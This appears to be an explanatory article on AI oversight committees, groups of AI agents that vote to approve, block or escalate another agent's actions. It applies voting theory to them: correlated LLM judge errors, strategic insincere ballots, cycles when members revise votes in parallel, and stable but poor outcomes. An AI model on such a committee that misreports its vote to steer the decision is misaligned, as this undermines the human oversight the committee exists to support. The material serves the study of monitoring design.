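# Repeated voting in AI oversight committees: does it settle, and on what?

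## What is an AI oversight committee, and what would it mean for its votes to settle?

An AI oversight committee is a group of AI agents that jointly decides whether another AI system may carry out an action. Each member votes, and a fixed rule turns the votes into a decision to approve the action, block it, or escalate it to a human. For example, the committee might oversee a coding agent, a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to write and run commands on a computer, and vote on whether it may run a command that deletes a database. Members may vote more than once, by revising their ballots after seeing the count, arguing and voting again, or moving on to the next case. Repeated voting may not settle, and even if it does, the committee may settle on a bad decision.

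The simplest form of AI oversight has one judge. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes such a design for coding agents. An LLM reads the user's task, the agent's history, the command and a report of the command's effects, then returns ALLOW or BLOCK with a short reason. After a BLOCK, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to choose a safer alternative. Other designs add a third answer. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), "Escalate" suspends the agent until a higher authority, such as a human approver, responds.

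### Why use several judges?

A single judge's mistake can let a harmful action through, but several fallible judges might catch what one misses. The classical argument for this is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. According to the summary in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), if each voter does better than chance and votes independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Seven independent members that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority about 97% of the time. *Voting-based Cooperation*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adds that a record of the votes lets people trace which agents chose what. It also lists two drawbacks, extra communication and the danger that a few agents gain most of the decision rights.

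Researchers have already built panels that work roughly this way. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents Paimon, a system whose agents write and run simulations of atoms and molecules. The agents sometimes make silent errors, where the simulation finishes and gives plausible but physically wrong numbers, so Paimon has a "critic committee". Before an agent submits a job or closes a task, several independent LLM calls review its record, and a vote combines their responses into a verdict of Pass, Revise or Fail. If the verdict is Revise, the agent receives feedback and tries again.

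A panel at the 2025 Agents4Science conference came closer to escalation. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, had three LLMs score each of 253 papers from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more, and the organisers accepted 48 of them. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini's scores were also the furthest from those of the human experts. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* reports on a proposal for overseeing AI systems themselves. In this framework, by Stanford researchers William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, pools of human or AI supervisors oversee a model that the user does not fully trust.

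The jury theorem, however, needs members that err independently, and LLMs tend to err on the same cases. Kohli gave nine models from seven families a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

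n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. For Kohli's panel the result is about 2.2 votes instead of nine. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which still leaves only about 3.5 independent votes. At these two correlations a committee of seven would be worth between 2.1 and 3.1 independent members.

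Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied the case nearest to oversight, in which each member either approves or rejects. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as code review and fact checking. Asking the same model again gave almost no new information, because the median correlation between repeated runs was 1.00. This is a problem for designs like Paimon's, whose critic appears to have consisted of repeated calls to one model in the published tests. Combining different models worked better, but by less than the jury theorem would predict. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, if each member is right 80% of the time and the correlations are those typical of models from different families, even an infinitely large committee deciding by majority would be wrong in 4 to 18 cases out of 100, compared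 with 20 for a single member.

### Disagreement over facts and over preferences

All of these measurements assume that a right answer exists and that a member who votes otherwise has made a mistake. Members can also disagree because their preferences differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that a ballot may express either a judgement or a preference.

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a folder. Two members may disagree about whether a backup exists, which is a question of fact that they could resolve by checking the server. Two other members may agree that the risk of losing data is 2% but disagree about whether that risk justifies interrupting a human. More evidence about the folder won't resolve this disagreement, because the members weigh delay and harm differently. An AI agent has a preference in this sense if its instructions or training lead it to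 rank the possible decisions in a certain order and act on that ranking, whether or not it feels anything.

Disagreements over facts and disagreements over preferences call for different theories. When members disagree over facts, the quality of a voting rule depends on how often it is right and how much harm its errors do. Li and Hai prove that the more harmful a wrong approval is, the more votes a committee should require before it approves. When members disagree over preferences, there is no correct answer to compare the decision with. The relevant theory is then social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual opinions into a decision, which covers which ways of combining them are fair and whether a member can gain by misstating its ranking.

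Authors sometimes conflate beliefs with preferences. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats agents' answers to a problem as their preferences and infers from Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining rankings fairly, that no optimal decision process exists. The inference is doubtful for a mathematics problem, because agents that propose different answers have no conflicting wishes to reconcile, and one can check which procedure finds the correct answer most often. Beliefs and preferences are harder to distinguish in an oversight committee, since a vote to block an action may come from a belief that it is dangerous, a low tolerance for danger, or both.

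### A committee of seven

The seven members of the following committee agree on the facts of a case and differ only in their order of preference for the three decisions.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Approve | Escalate | Block |
| 2 | Escalate | Block | Approve |
| 2 | Block | Escalate | Approve |

Each member votes for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. Voting theorists call this the plurality rule. Ties go to the more cautious option, with Block the most cautious, then Escalate, then Approve.

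If every member names its first choice, Approve gets 3 votes, Escalate 2 and Block 2, so the committee approves the action by plurality. Yet four of the seven members rank Approve last. In a head-to-head vote between Escalate and Approve, the Block supporters would side with Escalate, which would win 4 to 3. Escalate would also beat Block 5 to 2, with the votes of the three Approve supporters. Escalate is therefore the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Approve also loses to Block, 4 to 3, which makes it a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option head-to-head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the observation that plurality voting can elect a Condorcet loser to Jean-Charles de Borda in the 18th century.

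A vote is *sincere* if the member names its true first choice, and the count of 3, 2 and 2 is the sincere count. Suppose one of the two Block supporters sees this count and votes Escalate instead. Approve and Escalate then have 3 votes each, Block has 1, and the tie goes to Escalate. The member gets its second choice instead of its worst outcome. Its new vote is insincere and also *selfish*, meaning that the member chose it to get the outcome it prefers. A selfish vote can also be sincere, as when the three Approve supporters voted for their true first choice and won.

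Escalate was the best vote this member could cast. If the member had stayed with Block or switched to Approve, Approve would have won. A member's *best response* is the ballot that gives it the outcome it most prefers among those it can bring about while all other ballots stay the same.

The switch was also *myopic*, because the member considered only the immediate effect of its vote and not what others would do next. A more far-sighted Block supporter might have waited, since an Escalate supporter also ranks Approve last and could switch to Block first. That would tie Approve and Block at 3 to 3, and Block would win the tie. The risk of waiting is that Approve stands if nobody switches.

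After the Block supporter's switch, no member can get a better result by changing only its own vote. The Approve supporters cannot raise Approve above 3 votes, the remaining Block supporter cannot make Block win, and the member that switched would make Approve win again by returning to Block. The Escalate supporters already have the result they want. A set of ballots is a *Nash equilibrium* when no member can gain by changing only its own ballot. The sincere ballots were not a Nash equilibrium, because a Block supporter could gain by switching.

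### Can a better voting rule prevent this?

Plurality shares this weakness with every other voting rule for three or more options, apart from some exceptions that would suit a committee poorly: members can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved this result, known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, gives the conditions. The rule must always pick exactly one winner, without using chance, and at least three options must each be able to win under some set of ballots. If no member can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular member always gets its first choice. A rule that always returns the same decision is also safe from misreporting, as Shah notes in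 lecture slides on the theorem, but it fails the conditions because only one option can ever win.

The seven-member committee meets all the conditions. It has three options, a fixed order for breaking ties and no dictator, and any of the three decisions wins if enough members vote for it. Replacing plurality with a more elaborate rule would change which misreports benefit a member, and under which preferences, but could not remove every beneficial misreport.

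A committee can avoid the theorem in two ways, each with a drawback. The first is to vote on only two options, because the theorem does not hold for two. If the committee could only approve or block, four members would vote Block, three would vote Approve, and no member could gain by voting against its own preference. Strategic voting is possible here only because the committee can also ask a human. The second way is to use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) showed that the rules that then resist misreporting are lotteries over simple rules. Under each simple rule, either only one member affects the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. For example, a committee could draw one member at random and follow its first choice. It would then approve the action with a probability of 3 in 7, although a majority prefers each of the other two options to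 approval.

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable misreport exists for some set of preferences, and those preferences may be rare in practice. It also covers only a single change of ballot, not what happens when other members respond to it.

### Three kinds of repeated voting

Authors use similar words for three rather different processes. In *iterative voting*, members vote on one question, see the result, and may revise their ballots until nobody wants to. Only the final count takes effect. *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues) studies a version in which one member at a time changes its vote, and proves that the process must end under certain conditions. The members' preferences stay fixed, and they learn only how the others are voting.

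In *deliberation*, members discuss the case before they vote again and may change their minds about the case itself. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes one example, a system named ReConcile. Each LLM gives an answer and a confidence score, a vote weighted by confidence selects one answer, and the rounds continue until all the LLMs give the same answer. Deliberation suits disagreements over facts. When preferences differ, members can exchange arguments for a long time and still have reason to vote differently.

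A committee may also take a *series of binding decisions*, in which each vote takes effect before the next one begins. If the committee approves deleting a folder and the agent deletes it, a later vote to block the deletion comes too late. Each decision becomes the status quo for the next vote. Some decisions may concern the committee itself, such as the order for breaking ties, the number of votes needed for approval, or the admission of a new member.

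We can ask whether each process stops, whether its stopping point is stable, and whether the result is acceptable. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee meeting the next. Tillmann found that almost all debate systems end after a fixed number of rounds. These systems are certain to stop, but a member might have changed its answer if there had been another round.

A vote can be stable even when most members prefer a different outcome. Meir and colleagues point out that if all voters vote for the same candidate, no single voter can change the result. If all seven members of the example committee voted Block, their ballots would be a Nash equilibrium even though five of them prefer Escalate. The five could change the result by switching together. In a series of binding decisions, stability instead means that no proposal to change the status quo would pass. This could be because the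 members are content, or because of lock-in, a state that the committee's own procedures can no longer reverse.

Whether a result is acceptable depends on the standard used to judge it. Escalate is the natural choice under majority preference, because it beats both rivals among the seven members. The answer may differ if the result is judged by its consequences. Suppose the folder holds the only copy of a hospital's records and a hurried human approves whatever the committee sends. Block would then have been the better decision, no matter how stable the majority for Escalate was.

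## Does repeated voting on one question settle when each member votes for itself?

Repeated voting on one question always settles under plurality if members change their ballots one at a time, all ballots count equally, a fixed order breaks ties, and a member that changes its ballot votes for the option it wants to make the winner. If any of these conditions fails, selfish members may keep changing their ballots forever. Most other voting rules don't guarantee that voting will settle.

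Meir and colleagues proved the first version of this result in 2010, in the paper that began the formal study of iterative voting. Their model allows any opening ballots, sincere or not, and does not specify who moves next. Members see the current count but not each other's rankings. A member that can get a better outcome by changing its ballot may do so. The process stops when no member can, so the final ballots are a Nash equilibrium.

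Members in this model are myopic, meaning that they vote in each round as if it were the last. Meir (2017) explains in *Iterative Voting* that they do so because they know neither the others' preferences nor who will move next, and so have no reliable basis for a forecast. The model best suits small groups such as a committee of seven, where ties and one-vote margins are common. In a large electorate, a single ballot hardly ever changes the result, so almost any set of ballots is already an equilibrium.

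### Why plurality voting settles

The 2010 theorem covers plurality voting with equally weighted ballots, a fixed order for breaking ties, one mover at a time, and best responses. Meir and colleagues define a best response slightly more narrowly than usual, because the mover must also vote for the option that then wins. Under these conditions, the process reaches a Nash equilibrium whatever the opening ballots and the order of the movers. With m options and n members, it takes at most m²n² moves, which is 441 for three options and seven members. If the opening ballots are sincere, the proof in Meir's survey lowers the limit to n(m − 1), or 14 moves for the same committee.

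In the proof for a sincere start, an option is a contender if it is winning or would win with one more vote. A member whose favourite is winning has no reason to move, so the first mover switches its vote from a losing option to a contender, which becomes the new winner. The score needed to win has not fallen, and only the new winner has gained a vote, so any option that was out of contention before the move is still out afterwards. The option the mover left has lost a vote and is now out of contention too.

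The list of contenders can therefore shrink but never grow. Each time a member moves, it picks its favorite contender other than the one it is leaving. Any later move must take it to an option it passed over before, so it always moves down its own ranking. A member can step down a ranking of m options at most m − 1 times, so a committee of n members makes at most n(m − 1) moves.

If the opening ballots are insincere, a member may start out voting for an option it dislikes and later move up its ranking as well as down. The proof uses the fact that once a member leaves a losing option, that option's rivals keep enough votes that no single ballot can lift it back into first place. At most n ballots can leave each of the m options while it is losing. Between two such departures, members can only leave the current winner for something they like better, and each member can do that at most m − 1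 times in a row. Multiplying these limits gives the bound of m²n².

### How the order of moves decides the result

The theorem guarantees that the committee's voting will settle, but not on what. The seven-member committee's voting can end in two ways if members start from sincere ballots and change their votes one at a time.

| Change from the sincere ballots | Approve | Escalate | Block | Decision |
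|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 | Approve |
| One Block supporter votes Escalate | 3 | 3 | 1 | Escalate |
| One Escalate supporter votes Block | 3 | 1 | 3 | Block |
| All four of them switch at once | 3 | 2 | 2 | Approve |

If a Block supporter moves first, the committee reaches the Escalate equilibrium from the earlier example. If an Escalate supporter moves first, its best response is to make Block win, because Escalate loses even with its vote.

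Block is also an equilibrium, because no member can get a result it prefers by changing only its own vote. The two Block supporters already have their favourite result. If the member that switched goes back to Escalate, Approve wins, which that member likes least. The other Escalate supporter cannot make Escalate win on its own. The three Approve supporters like Block least, but if one of them switched to Escalate, Block would still lead with three votes, against two each for Approve and Escalate. Escalate would win with three votes if the switched member returned to it and one Approve supporter joined, but members cannot coordinate in the model.

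The same preferences therefore lead to Escalate or Block depending on which member moves first. In an AI committee, that could be the model that responds fastest or the one a program calls first. Meir and colleagues ask whether a chairperson could arrange the order to make a particular option win. In this committee, a chairperson who can pick the first mover can choose between Escalate and Block.

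### What happens when members vote in parallel?

Suppose all four members who rank Approve last revise their ballots at the same time. Each sees the sincere count and chooses its best response, assuming nobody else will move. The two Escalate supporters switch to Block, and the two Block supporters switch to Escalate. The count is still 3, 2 and 2, so Approve wins again. Each of the four could now get its favourite by returning to its sincere ballot if the others stayed put, so they all switch back, and Approve wins a third time. They can go on swapping forever. Meir and colleagues used a similar, smaller example, in which two voters keep exchanging ballots, to show that simultaneous moves can prevent convergence.

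The committee approves the action in every round. An engineer who logged only the decisions would conclude that the committee had settled, although any one of the four could overturn the result by changing its vote while the others kept theirs. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would not help, because the committee would approve the action however many rounds were run.

AI committees are especially exposed to this problem because software can query all the members at once, and querying them one by one makes voting slower. Committees built from copies of one model have a further weakness. Li and Hai found that such copies vote alike, so they would probably react to the same count in the same way at the same time, cancelling out each other's efforts.

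Other games show a similar pattern. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied players who all respond at once in randomly generated potential games, where a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its action. They proved that with two players and enough possible actions, play quickly falls into a two-step cycle next to two different Nash equilibria. The committee's cycle has the same shape, since one move by one member would take it to either the Escalate or the Block equilibrium. With three or more players, simulations usually reached an equilibrium, but this is only mildly reassuring for a committee because members that share a ranking and move together behave like a single player. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies convergence and cycles among plurality voters who move at once.

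A little randomness breaks the cycle in the seven-member committee. Suppose each of the four dissenters tosses a coin in every round and revises its ballot only on heads. The switches towards Block and towards Escalate then cancel out with probability 3/8. Otherwise, chance puts one of the two options ahead of the other, that option beats Approve, and the committee reaches an equilibrium. This takes 1.6 rounds on average.

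### Dropping the other conditions

Some committees give their members unequal votes, as ReConcile does with its confidence scores. Voting with unequal weights may never settle, even if members move one at a time and always vote for the new winner. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which three members with weights of 1, 2 and 3 choose among options a, b, c and d. Other voters, who never change their ballots, have already given 1 vote to b, 2 to c and 3 to d. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Member 1 ranks the options c, d, b, a; member 2 ranks them b, c, a, d; and member 3 ranks them a, b, c, d. In each row of the table below, one member has made its best response to the row above.

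| Member 1 (weight 1) | Member 2 (weight 2) | Member 3 (weight 3) | Votes for a, b, c, d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | b | a | 3, 3, 3, 3 | a |
| d | b | a | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d |
| d | c | a | 3, 1, 4, 4 | c |
| d | c | b | 0, 4, 4, 4 | b |
| c | c | b | 0, 4, 5, 3 | c |
| c | b | b | 0, 6, 3, 3 | b |

Member 3 then goes back to a, which restores the sincere ballots in the first row. The proof for equal weights fails here because a heavy member can make an abandoned option competitive again. Option a has no votes in the last three rows, yet it wins as soon as member 3 returns to it. With only two weighted members, the process settles as long as each votes for the new winner.

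Convergence depends on the requirement that a member who switches must vote for the new winner. Take a committee of three in which ties go to Block first, then Escalate, then Approve. One member always votes Block. A cautious member ranks Block first, Escalate second and Approve last, and a permissive member has the opposite ranking. At the start the cautious member votes Escalate and the permissive member votes Approve, so all three options tie and Block wins. The permissive member then switches to Escalate, which wins with two votes.

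The cautious member can restore Block either by voting for it or by moving its ballot to Approve, which recreates the three-way tie. Both moves produce its favourite outcome, so both are best responses in the ordinary sense. If it chooses Approve, the permissive member joins it there and Approve wins. The cautious member then returns to Escalate, Block wins the tie again, and the ballots are back where they began. If it had voted for Block instead, Block would have had two votes and the process would have ended.

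Meir, Polukarov and colleagues call a change of vote a *direct reply* if it makes the newly chosen option win. They proved that voting converges when members make only direct replies, even if they do not always choose the best outcome available. A committee could enforce this in software by rejecting any other change of ballot.

Random tie-breaking can also lead to cycles, though it seems fairer than a fixed order. In another example from the same paper, three members choose among a, b, c and a compromise x, which each values at 4. Member 1 values a, b and c at 7, 3 and 0, member 2 values them at 0, 7 and 3, and member 3 values them at 3, 0 and 7. They start by voting for a, b and x, so each of these options wins with a probability of one third. This lottery is worth (0 + 7 + 4)/3, or about 3.7, to member 2, so it switches to x to get a certain 4.

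Now that x has two votes, member 3 can switch from x to c and create a lottery between a, c and x, which is worth about 4.7 to member 3 but only 3.7 to member 1. Member 1 therefore switches to x, member 2 switches to b, member 3 goes back to x, and member 1 goes back to a. After six moves, the ballots are the same as at the start. If all members start by voting sincerely and use best responses, the process ends within nm moves even when ties are broken at random. A committee that wants to treat all options equally can also draw the tie-breaking order at random and announce it before voting begins, as Meir and colleagues suggested in 2010. The order then counts as fixed for the theorem.

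A tie-break can cause cycles even without randomness if it does not follow a single order. *Convergence of Iterative Scoring Rules* (Lev and Rosenschein, 2016) gives an example in which b beats c, c beats d, and d beats b in ties. If option a also loses to c but beats d, two plurality voters can keep changing their votes in an endless cycle through c, b, d and a.

### Three degrees of acyclicity

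Since some of these cycles are easier to avoid than others, Meir, Polukarov and colleagues distinguish three properties:

- **Strong acyclicity** means that every sequence of improving moves ends, whoever moves and whichever improving ballot it chooses.
- **Restricted acyclicity** means that members can adopt some way of choosing among their improving ballots that guarantees an end for any order of movers.
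- **Weak acyclicity** means that from any set of ballots, at least one sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium, although other sequences may go round in circles.

Plurality with a fixed order for ties has restricted acyclicity, because voting always ends if members make only direct replies. When ties are broken at random, it is only weakly acyclic. For plurality with unequal weights, the 2016 paper leaves even weak acyclicity as a conjecture. Weak acyclicity is still useful in practice, because if chance decides which member moves and which improving ballot it casts, the process will eventually follow a sequence that ends. Meir offers this as part of the reason simulations almost never get stuck in a cycle, even under rules that permit one.

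Very few familiar rules are strongly acyclic. A dictatorship is, because only one member can change the result. Another, which Meir and colleagues take from the game theorist Nikolai Kukushkin, puts the options in a fixed order and elects the first one that any member votes for. An oversight committee could use this rule by blocking the action if anyone votes Block, escalating it if no one votes Block but someone votes Escalate, and approving it only if everyone votes Approve. Such a committee would always settle when its members moved one at a time, but a single member could block any action.

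### Do other voting rules settle?

A scoring rule gives each option points according to its place on each ballot and elects the option with the most points. Plurality gives one point to the top option. The *veto* rule gives one point to every option except the last, so each member in effect names the option it most wants to rule out. Lev and Rosenschein proved that veto converges from any opening ballots if ties are broken in a fixed order and members use best responses, and that no scoring rule other than plurality and veto does so.

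Under veto, a member's best response is to veto the current winner, which frees the option it was vetoing before. Lev and Rosenschein show that in any cycle the freed option would have to win every time. Each member would then free options it likes less and less, which cannot continue for more than n(m − 2) moves. In the seven-member committee, voting under veto settles at once. The three Approve supporters veto Block and the other four members veto Approve. Escalate wins because nobody vetoes it, and no single member can change the result by switching its veto.

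The Borda rule, which uses the whole ranking, can instead produce a cycle. With four options, each ballot gives 3 points to the first, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. In Lev and Rosenschein's example, member 1 truly ranks the options a, b, c, d, and member 2 ranks them c, d, b, a. The members take turns, and the cycle below occurs if the tie-breaking order puts b first.

| Member 1's ballot | Member 2's ballot | Points for a, b, c, d | Winner |
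|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | c, d, b, a | 3, 3, 4, 2 | c |
| b, a, d, c | c, d, b, a | 2, 4, 3, 3 | b |
| b, a, d, c | d, c, a, b | 3, 3, 2, 4 | d |
| a, b, c, d | d, c, a, b | 4, 2, 3, 3 | a |

Member 2 then returns to its sincere ballot, c wins again, and the cycle repeats. A Borda ballot lets a member move the current winner to the bottom and raise another option to the top, and the other member can respond in the same way. The same problem affects rules that give one point to each of a member's top two or more options and leave at least two options without a point (veto leaves only one). All the counterexamples in this part of the paper use at least four options, while the seven-member committee has three.

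For Borda, Meir's survey also reports cases where no sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium, so even weak acyclicity fails. These cases have only two voters, though, and larger committees may do better. Rules that do not award points by position mostly do no better in theory, as Koolyk and others found for several of them. Approval voting, in which a member may support any number of options, does have restricted acyclicity.

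### Can members vote in a way that guarantees an end?

One remedy is to limit how members may change their ballots. Meir's survey describes several such limits, including one called *second chance*. Under this rule, a member moves its second choice to the top of its ballot if the current winner is neither its first nor its second choice. Members that start with sincere ballots and follow this rule change their ballots at most once each, so the process has to end.

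In the seven-member committee, second chance always leads to Escalate if members move one at a time. If a Block supporter moves first, Escalate wins immediately. If an Escalate supporter moves first, Block wins temporarily, but the three Approve supporters then move to Escalate one after another, and the third gives it a majority. Under ordinary best responses, these three would not have moved, because none of them could change the result alone.

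Second chance has a worse effect when members move simultaneously. The four members who rank Approve last swap votes once, which leaves each voting for its second choice, and the rule then allows no further change. Approve wins and the cycle stops, but the result is not a Nash equilibrium, because any one of the four could still get a better result by switching back. According to Meir, most convergence results for limits of this kind also assume that everyone starts by voting sincerely and follows the same rule.

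Another idea is to give members a slight preference for sincerity, so that a member votes for its true first choice whenever its ballot makes no difference. Meir and colleagues found that this can remove every equilibrium. Suppose two members vote by plurality on a, b, c and d, and ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet. Member 1 ranks the options c, a, b, d, and member 2 ranks them d, b, a, c. If both vote sincerely, c wins. Member 2 then switches to b, and member 1 responds by switching to a, which wins.

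Without a preference for sincerity, the process would end there, because member 1 needs to keep voting for a to stop b from winning, and member 2 cannot beat a with any ballot. With a slight preference for sincerity, member 2 goes back to voting for d, since its ballot no longer matters. Member 1 can then return to c and win, and the sequence starts again. Committees of language models may cycle in the same way if their instructions ask members to vote honestly unless a strategic vote would help.

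Members could instead slightly prefer to abstain when their ballots make no difference. Meir's survey reports that at most one member of such a committee still votes at equilibrium. The committee would then lose much of its record of who supported what.

### Voting under uncertainty

Real members may not know the exact count, because ballots can arrive late or the count a member sees may be out of date. *Local dominance*, a model that Meir developed with Lev and Rosenschein, describes a cautious way to vote in this situation. A member considers every count in which each option's total is within r votes of its reported total. It changes its ballot only if the new ballot would never give it a worse result under any of these counts and would give it a better result under at least one.

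Under plurality, a member following local dominance treats the options that trail the leader by no more than about 2r votes as serious contenders. If its own option is no longer among them, it moves to a contender it prefers to at least one other contender, if there is one. If its option is still a contender, it generally stays put unless it likes that option least among the contenders. Meir's survey reports that plurality voting under local dominance settles from any opening ballots and for any order of moves, even if members have different levels of uncertainty. This guarantee is stronger than the one for best responses.

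If everyone on the seven-member committee allows for an error of one vote per option, nobody moves. A Block supporter knows that Block might be one vote short, and that switching to Escalate could then hand the victory to Approve. The Escalate supporters reason the same way about Escalate. This caution also prevents the endless exchange of ballots in parallel voting. But the committee stays with Approve, even though any one of four members could have got an outcome it preferred by switching.

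In the simulations that Meir describes, strategic moves became more common as uncertainty rose from a low level, then less common as it rose further. The guarantee also depends on how members deal with uncertainty. If they instead choose the ballot that minimises their worst-case regret, and their levels of uncertainty differ, there may be no equilibrium.

### Several linked questions

An oversight committee may have to decide on an action and its conditions together. In *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty*, Kavner, Meir and colleagues (2023) studied votes on several issues at once, in which a member may change its vote on one issue at a time. They found that cycles can occur even if every issue has only two options, a simple majority decides each issue, and only one member changes its vote at a time.

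Their example has three voters and two issues. It could describe a committee that decides whether a coding agent must work in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and whether a human must watch it. Member 1 always wants a human to watch and wants a sandbox only if nobody is watching. Member 2 never wants a sandbox, but wants a human to watch what comes out of the sandbox if there is one. Member 3 always wants a sandbox and never wants a human to watch.

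When the members vote sincerely, the committee adopts neither the sandbox nor the human. This is the worst outcome for member 1, so it votes for the sandbox, which then has a majority. A sandbox without a human is the worst outcome for member 2, so it votes for the human, and both safeguards are in place. Member 1 then sees no need for the sandbox and withdraws its vote, after which member 2 sees no need for the human and does the same. The committee again has neither safeguard, and the cycle repeats. At each point only one member has a best response that changes anything, so a different order of moves would not avoid the cycle. The problem differs from cycles among successive proposals because none of these votes is binding.

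Local dominance always settles a single plurality vote, but Kavner and colleagues show that it does not always settle linked ones. Uncertainty about one issue can also leave a member unsure of what it wants on another. They prove that local dominance does settle votes on yes-or-no issues if either of two conditions also holds. The first condition is that the issues can be put in one order, shared by all members, in which each member's preference on an issue depends only on the results of earlier ones. The sandbox example does not meet this condition, because member 1's view of the sandbox depends on the human while member 2's view of the human depends on the sandbox. The second is that each member is always more certain about the votes on the issue it is changing than about those on the others. A committee could arrange this by giving a member a fresh count for an issue just before it votes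 on it.

Cycles also became very rare in simulations once members were uncertain of the vote count. Kavner and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of preferences for each combination of 7 to 19 members and two to five yes-or-no issues, and counted a process as a cycle if it had not ended after 50,000 rounds. Cycles were common when members knew the exact count, but only five of the sampled cases cycled when members were uncertain by at least one vote per issue. The preferences were drawn independently and at random, though, and members built from similar models may have preferences that depend on each other in more regular ways.

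## Is the outcome acceptable once the votes have settled?

A committee can settle on an option that every member dislikes. But if members vote sincerely in the first round, repeated plurality voting cannot elect an option with far fewer first-choice supporters than the winner of that first vote. Under some assumptions, it also leaves members slightly more satisfied on average. Both results concern only the members' own preferences, so neither shows that the decision is good for the people it affects.

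### Stable outcomes that nobody wants

Suppose all seven members of a committee rank Approve last but vote for it, perhaps because the software fills in Approve on every ballot by default. Like the earlier seven votes for Block, these ballots are a Nash equilibrium because no single member can change the result. Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues point out in *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting* that an option every voter ranks last can win in equilibrium in any plurality vote with at least three voters.

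To separate plausible equilibria from absurd ones, Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, consider only equilibria that members reach by a series of best responses from sincere ballots. They argue that members know nothing about each other's votes in the first round, so a myopic member has no reason to misreport. The sincere start is essential because a process that began with seven votes for Approve would end there at once.

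This argument may fail for an AI committee. If the software carries over ballots from the previous case or starts from a default, the members don't start from sincere ballots, and the guarantees below don't apply.

Another approach is to assume that members occasionally vote for the wrong option by accident. In an example from Obraztsova and colleagues, three voters all prefer a to b but vote for b. If each has a small probability ε of voting for a by mistake, any two of them split their votes with probability 2ε(1 − ε). When they split, the third voter's ballot decides the result, so that voter does better by voting for a, and the bad equilibrium disappears. However, some plurality votes have no equilibrium that survives such mistakes.

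### How far can the result fall below the sincere one?

Brânzei and colleagues measure the damage from selfish voting with the *dynamic price of anarchy*. Using the scores from the sincere ballots, they divide the sincere winner's score by the score of the option that wins at equilibrium. They then take the largest ratio over all possible preferences and all equilibria that best responses can reach from sincere ballots. An additive version subtracts the scores instead of dividing them.

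"Quality" here means an option's sincere score under the voting rule in use. This is the number of members who rank the option first under plurality, the number who do not rank it last under veto, and the option's total points under Borda.

| Rule | Number of options | Worst case at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Any | The winner has one first-choice supporter fewer than the sincere winner |
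| Veto | Three | The winner has one point fewer than the sincere winner |
| Veto | Four or more | The ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of options |
| Borda | Four or more | The ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of voters |

The plurality bound and convergence from a sincere start both follow from the fact that an option that is out of contention never returns to it. An option that starts two votes behind the leader can therefore never win.

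Veto can do much worse with four options. For that case, the construction in Brânzei and colleagues' proof has 53 voters, only two of whom rank the sincere winner last. After a long series of best responses, the voting settles on an option that 37 of the 53 rank last. Many of those 37 have switched their vetoes to block other options, and by the end no single voter can remove it.

In the seven-member committee, both equilibria lose one supporter, the most possible under plurality, so both score worse than the sincere result. Yet four of the seven members prefer either of them to Approve. Counting first choices doesn't reflect this because it gives a member's second choice no more weight than its last. Brânzei and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of score is debatable and mention the sum of the members' utilities (how much each member values the outcome) as an alternative.

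### Counting second choices

A simple estimate of this sum gives an option 2 points for each member who ranks it first, 1 for each who ranks it second, and none for each who ranks it last. These Borda points are used here to judge the outcome, while the committee still votes by plurality.

| Decision | How the committee reaches it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Everyone votes sincerely | 3 × 2 = 6 |
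| Escalate | A Block supporter moves first | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9 |
| Block | An Escalate supporter moves first | 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6 |

The total rises by half when the votes settle on Escalate and stays the same when they settle on Block. Selfish voting can therefore help the members as a group or do nothing for them, depending on who moves first.

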